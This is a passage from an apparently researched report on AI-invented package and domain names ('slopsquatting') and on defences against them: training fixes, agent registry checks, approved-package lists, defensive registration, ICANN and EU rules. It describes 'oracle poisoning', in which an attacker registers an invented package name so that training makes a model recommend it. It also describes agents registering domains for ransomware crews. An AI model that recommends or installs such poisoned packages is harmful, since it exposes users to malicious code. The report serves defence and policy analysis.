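total penalty = 1.00 × R + 1.25 × F + 1.00 × C

R rises when the model gives real package names a low probability. F rises when it gives invented names a high probability compared with the original model. C rises when the model gives the surrounding text and code a low probability, and including it keeps the model's other writing stable. In an early version without C, the model became much worse at programming and sometimes didn't stop writing.

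The researchers tried the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models:

| Model | Invented names, before | Invented names, after | Average coding score, before | Average coding score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| 16 billion parameters | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4 | 73.2 |

These are large reductions, but AI companies compete on coding scores and might not accept a loss of four points. The starting rates are high because the researchers chose 20 tasks that provoked invented names. The 40 test questions were reworded versions of those tasks, so the results show that the repair works on reworded tasks but don't show whether it works on new ones. Both models are also small, and the study covered only Python.

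The method checks whether a name exists, but not whether it is the right one. In a task about web servers, training nearly eliminated the invented names wsgi and asgi and made the model favour uvicorn and wsgiref. Programmers do install uvicorn, which is a real web server, but wsgiref comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed.

An attacker can exploit this weakness by registering an invented name before the AI company copies PyPI's list. The company then trains the model as if the name were real, which makes the model recommend it more often, and nothing in the process reveals the error. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and recommend auditing the list for such names before training.

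Churilov uses the rate at which people register invented names to estimate how often the conditions for oracle poisoning arise. Only about 1% of the names were registered in six months, but one poisoned name could reach every user of the model. An AI company could reduce the risk by excluding recently registered names from training, so that training neither encourages nor discourages their use.

### Checks by coding agents

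Training can't teach a model about packages that appear afterwards, so an agent also needs to look names up. In *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding*, Sean Park of the security firm Trend Micro tested how much this helps. Park first gave 100 web-programming tasks to 11 models, mostly from 2025. Most answers contained no invented packages, but some contained two to four.

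Park then took the ten tasks that had produced the most invented names and ran them by hand on coding agents. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many names as the models alone. Cursor, another coding tool, invented even fewer when given a documentation service, a web search service and a tool for breaking problems into steps, but it still invented some.

The test probably exaggerates how much the agents helped. Because Park picked the ten worst tasks, a second attempt would probably have gone better even without an agent. Some of the names may also have come from the tasks, which an AI model wrote. The tasks' listed topics include a library called WaveSocket, and Park later gives "wave" plus "socket" as an example of how agents make up names. At least one supposedly made-up name, opentelemetry, is a correct import name.

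None of Cursor's three additions was a simple lookup in PyPI. Park describes the names as checked against a live index, but also reports that Cursor borrowed an npm plugin's name for a Python project without verifying that PyPI had it. The test is therefore better evidence about web search than about a proper registry check.

An AI company could build a better check into the command that its agent uses to install packages. The command would query the right registry, check the package's age and owner, and, if something seemed wrong, ask the user. The model couldn't skip this step as it can skip a web search. Spira and colleagues found that whether an agent searched the web depended on how the user worded the request.

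Confirming that the package exists wouldn't be enough. In another of Park's experiments, OpenAI's Deep Research recommended installing starlette-reverse-proxy, an invented name. A squatter could have registered that name first, and the package would then have passed the check.

Even good checks by the large AI companies wouldn't cover everyone, because anyone can download an open-weight model and build an agent without those checks. An AI company also can't know which of two real packages a particular customer trusts.

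### Lists of approved names

Quillmere knows which packages it trusts, so its systems can refuse every name that isn't on a list of them, whether an agent invented the name, misspelled it or copied it from a malicious skill.

To do this, Quillmere would set up its own package repository, fill it with approved packages and configure its installers to use nothing else. When an agent requested a package that wasn't in the repository, the installation would fail and somebody would review the request. Quillmere would also have to block access to the public registries from its network, because an agent can make pip use a different registry with one command-line option.

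The amount of review work depends on how often agents need new packages. In Schipper's check of one computer, coding agents had tried to install 34 package names in a month. A person could review that many, and colleagues would often need the same ones. Bloom estimates nearly 350 installations a month on a developer's machine, which suggests a heavier load, although many may be repeats. A reviewer with too many requests may start approving everything.

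Approving a name isn't enough if its owner can change the code. TanStack's packages would have been on many companies' approved lists when attackers published malicious versions of them. Quillmere should therefore approve exact versions and record their fingerprints, which means reviewing updates too.

Large companies don't seem to use such lists everywhere. Hertz's harmless test packages ran on what appeared to be two Fortune 500 companies' networks within an hour, which an enforced list would have prevented. Individuals and small firms rarely have anyone to maintain a list, but they can use someone else's. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has long offered packages that its volunteers select and maintain.

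An agent that could visit only a list of approved web addresses would be nearly useless for research. Quillmere could instead let its agents read most sites but enter passwords or make payments only on approved domains. That would stop an agent from entering a password on a fake staff benefits portal, even if the portal's domain contained no trademark.

### Registering names defensively

A brand's owner knows its own products and doesn't need anyone's permission to register an available domain. It can act before anyone is harmed, whereas a UDRP complaint comes after the damage has started and takes about two months.

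Registering the invented domains can also be cheap for a rich company. Unit 42's figures imply about 270 of them per brand, which would cost about $2,700 a year at about $10 each. That is less than the $3,000 that two WIPO complaints cost before lawyers' fees. But other models would invent more names, which would raise the cost.

Owners also can't foresee every name an imitator might register. ICANN adopted the UDRP but didn't register icann-udrp.support. In ICANN's *Joint Session* (2026), a meeting between its board and business groups, Philippe Fouquart, who represents internet providers, described somebody else registering that name and putting up a copy of ICANN's website.

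A large brand can go further and run its own domain ending. Define Gravity's *Governance at Scale vs Truth at Scale* explains that the brand then sets the rules for every name under that ending, but impersonators can still use other endings. Quillmere would control benefits.quillmere and any other name an agent invented under .quillmere, but not quillmerebenefits.com. The $227,000 evaluation fee makes this a poor choice for most companies.

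Small software projects have a different problem. They can register packages for free, but PyPI treats empty placeholders as squatting. Many invented names also describe a task without suggesting any project, so they have no natural owner.

### Who writes the rules?

Somebody also has to decide what each party must do, and every namespace has its own way of deciding:

| Namespace | Who decides | How the rules change | A recent example |
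|---|---|---|---|
| Domains such as .com | ICANN's community and board | A public policy process, or negotiated changes to contracts | A year from the request for a study to draft rules on linked domains |
| PyPI | The Python Software Foundation and PyPI's maintainers | Public proposals, or changes to PyPI's own policies | About two years to accept a standard for reserved prefixes, with no public rules yet on who qualifies |
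| npm | GitHub | A company decision | Nearly four months from the report of the trusted publishing flaw to the announced fix |
| Private tool directories, such as ClawHub | The operator | The operator's decision | Protection for official scopes after a security firm reported the gap |

A private owner can act faster because it doesn't need anyone's agreement, but GitHub's four months show that it won't always do so. Its users can't veto a change they dislike or force it to act. ICANN's process gives registrars, governments, businesses and civil society a chance to object first, but it favours groups that can afford to attend meetings for years. PyPI is somewhere in between, since anyone can join its debates but a few people make the decisions.

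### Does AI change ICANN's job?

ICANN published a post by Matt Larson on March 24, 2026, in response to frequent questions about how AI affects its mission (ICANN, 2026). According to Define Gravity's summary, Larson says that AI doesn't change ICANN's core mission or the basic design of the DNS, but does bring more lookups by machines, abuse on a larger scale and better tools for detecting abuse. Larson also pointed out that people could use AI to mass-produce contributions to policy debates, which would be a serious problem for a process built on public comments.

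A DNS resolver handles an agent's query the same way as a person's. ICANN's bylaws limit it to coordinating names and numbers, and its contracts bind registries and registrars, not AI companies. So although ICANN can require a registrar to act against a phishing domain, it can't require an AI company to make its agent check a domain before entering a password there.

But ICANN may need new rules even if its mission stays the same. At the ICANN board's March meeting, board member Sarah Deutsch mentioned AI agents that were reportedly registering domains on their own. She wondered how a trademark owner could prove bad faith under the UDRP if the holder said the agent had done all the work. A panel could reasonably treat the agent's choice as the holder's, because the holder accepted the registration terms. Otherwise squatters could avoid the bad-faith test by letting software choose the names.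 A holder who gives up the name as soon as someone complains would have a better excuse than one who asks for money.

### Can the rules keep up?

At the same meeting, Mason Cole, who chairs ICANN's Business Constituency, said that DNS abuse happens in hours or days, while ICANN takes years to make policy. ICANN defines DNS abuse as phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. Cole expected the ICANN community to finish its current policy on DNS abuse in late 2027.

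That policy concerns linked domains. A registrar that finds one phishing domain currently doesn't have to check whether the same customer holds others. The draft in *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), from GNSO, the part of ICANN that develops policy for endings such as .com, would require it to investigate. The registrar would look for domains with the same account, similar names or shared servers, but only among its own customers. It would have to act "promptly", with no fixed deadline.

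This would help against a squatter who registers a hundred invented domains through one account, because once somebody proved that one was a phishing site, the registrar would have to look at the rest. It wouldn't help if the squatter spread the domains across registrars, or before one of the domains did harm.

In an ICANN study, researchers using only public technical data found linked domains for 56.4% of recently registered domains on blocklists, according to Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden*. But their method detected only 4.6% of the blocklisted domains before the blocklists did, partly because many registries sent ICANN their data once a week. The researchers estimate that the figure would be 10% if the data arrived after 30 minutes. Registrars could do better because they can also see customers' accounts and payments.

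The work has gone faster than planned. In June 2026, the plan was to publish a draft in February 2027 and send the final report to GNSO's council by June 2027, according to NCSG (2026), the group for non-commercial users. The draft came out on August 18, 2026, about six months early. The council and ICANN's board must still approve the final version, and registrars will then need time to comply. The Business Constituency predicted in its *BC Comment on The Preliminary Issue Report* (2025) that enforceable rules would take two years or more, which still looks realistic.

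A rule that takes years to write can still work quickly afterwards if it is general enough. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act promptly on well-evidenced reports of DNS abuse. This requirement covers a phishing site that imitates a bank, whether a person or a model produced the site's name.

Making registrars comply is the harder part. Trustname, which advertised itself as a "bulletproof" registrar, left domains impersonating banks and a tax agency online for weeks. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) reports that ICANN sent it four breach notices within 78 days and ended its accreditation in August 2026. Trustname was the first registrar to lose its accreditation over DNS abuse, more than two years after the requirement took effect. When a registrar loses its accreditation, ICANN moves its domains to another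 registrar and the holders keep them. This includes the domains of any remaining phishing sites, which the new registrar must deal with under the same contract.

At ICANN's June panel *Current and Coming Impact of Artificial Intelligence on DNS Abuse* (2026), researchers from ICANN and NetBeacon said their data showed no general surge in abuse so far. They did see signs of automation, but criminals were generating domain names with programs long before language models existed. ICANN's researchers also saw a change in abuse on subdomains of shared services, and speculated that it involved services that language models recommend to developers. Such data may miss harm to agents, because an agent that gives its password to a fake site may never report it.

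Gabriel Andrews, an American law enforcement officer on the same panel, gave an example of what may come. A group that broke into computers for ransomware gangs used language models to sort through expiring domains. AI agents then registered the best ones through registrars' automated interfaces. Andrews said a court order to seize a domain took about 30 days on average. ICANN plans a second policy on safeguards for those interfaces but hasn't started work on it.

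### What European law requires

The European Union's NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate data on who holds each domain. They must have procedures for verifying the data and respond within 72 hours to requests for access from people with a legitimate reason. The directive's introduction says they should verify at least one way of contacting the holder, either before or after registration.

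The squatter behind quillmerebenefits.com could pass this check with any working email address. The access rule may be more useful, because it could help Quillmere find out who holds the domain or link it to other domains.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to take due care when they use other people's components, including open-source packages, and to keep a list of at least the main components in each product. Most of these duties apply from December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses in their products within 24 hours of learning about them.

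If an agent adds a squatted package to a product that Quillmere sells, Quillmere can't avoid this duty by blaming the agent. The act therefore gives companies a legal reason to keep lists of approved packages. A registry such as PyPI doesn't take on the same responsibility merely by hosting packages. The act has lighter rules for organisations that support open-source projects used in commercial products. It doesn't generally cover programs that a company writes only for itself, although a squatted package could do just as much damage there.

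### Suspend first or investigate first?

An agent can act on a name within seconds, so a registry or registrar may want to suspend a suspicious name before investigating it. But the suspension will sometimes be a mistake, and an honest owner may lose a website, its email or a package that thousands of projects install.

Suppose a report has probability p of being right, and checking it takes w days. A malicious name does D dollars of harm a day. An honest owner loses S dollars a day for the r days it takes to reverse a wrongful suspension. Suspending first is better when

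p × D × w > (1 − p) × S × r

In this made-up example, checking takes two days, a malicious name does $5,000 of harm a day, and a suspension costs an honest owner $2,000 a day:

| Chance that the report is right | Time to reverse a mistake | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm to honest owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 days | $9,000 | $400 |
| 90% | 60 days | $9,000 | $12,000 |
| 10% | 2 days | $1,000 | $3,600 |

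Immediate suspension requires both strong evidence, such as a copied bank login page, and a quick way to reverse mistakes. Sharing a server or reseller with a phishing site is weak evidence, because thousands of unrelated customers may use the same one.

CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* reports that commenters broadly supported checking linked domains but asked for safeguards against acting on weak connections between them. The Business Constituency (2026), whose members often want faster action, agrees that a registrar should confirm the first case of abuse before checking linked domains, because reports can be wrong. The draft policy requires linked domains to be investigated but doesn't require them to be suspended automatically.

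Hijacked domains need different treatment from malicious ones. If criminals break into a bakery's website and add a phishing page, suspending the domain also cuts off the bakery's email, whereas the hosting company can remove just the page. ISPCP, the group for internet providers, warns that treating both kinds of domain the same way would be unjust to the owners of hijacked ones. The draft policy excludes hijacked domains from its new check.

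AI could help registrars sort abuse reports, but attackers could use it to write convincing false ones against a competitor. On the June panel, Rowena Shoo of NetBeacon said that AI tools used against abuse can hallucinate and be overconfident, and that people should usually oversee them. A registrar could let software suspend a new domain with a copied login page but require a person to approve suspending one that has been in use for ten years.

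The owner also needs to know what happened and whom to contact. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to give users reasons when they remove content, and larger platforms must accept complaints for at least six months afterwards. The Act probably covers npm. But a right to complain is of little use to a suspended business unless it gets an answer within a day or two. CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, an opinion piece, describes how an appeal against one of ICANN's own decisions lasted eleven years and ended without a ruling.

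Package registries can often avoid such a drastic choice. PyPI can quarantine a suspicious project, which stops people from installing it but lets an administrator restore it. When attackers publish a bad version of a popular package, the registry can block that version and leave the older ones available, so most projects keep working while somebody investigates.
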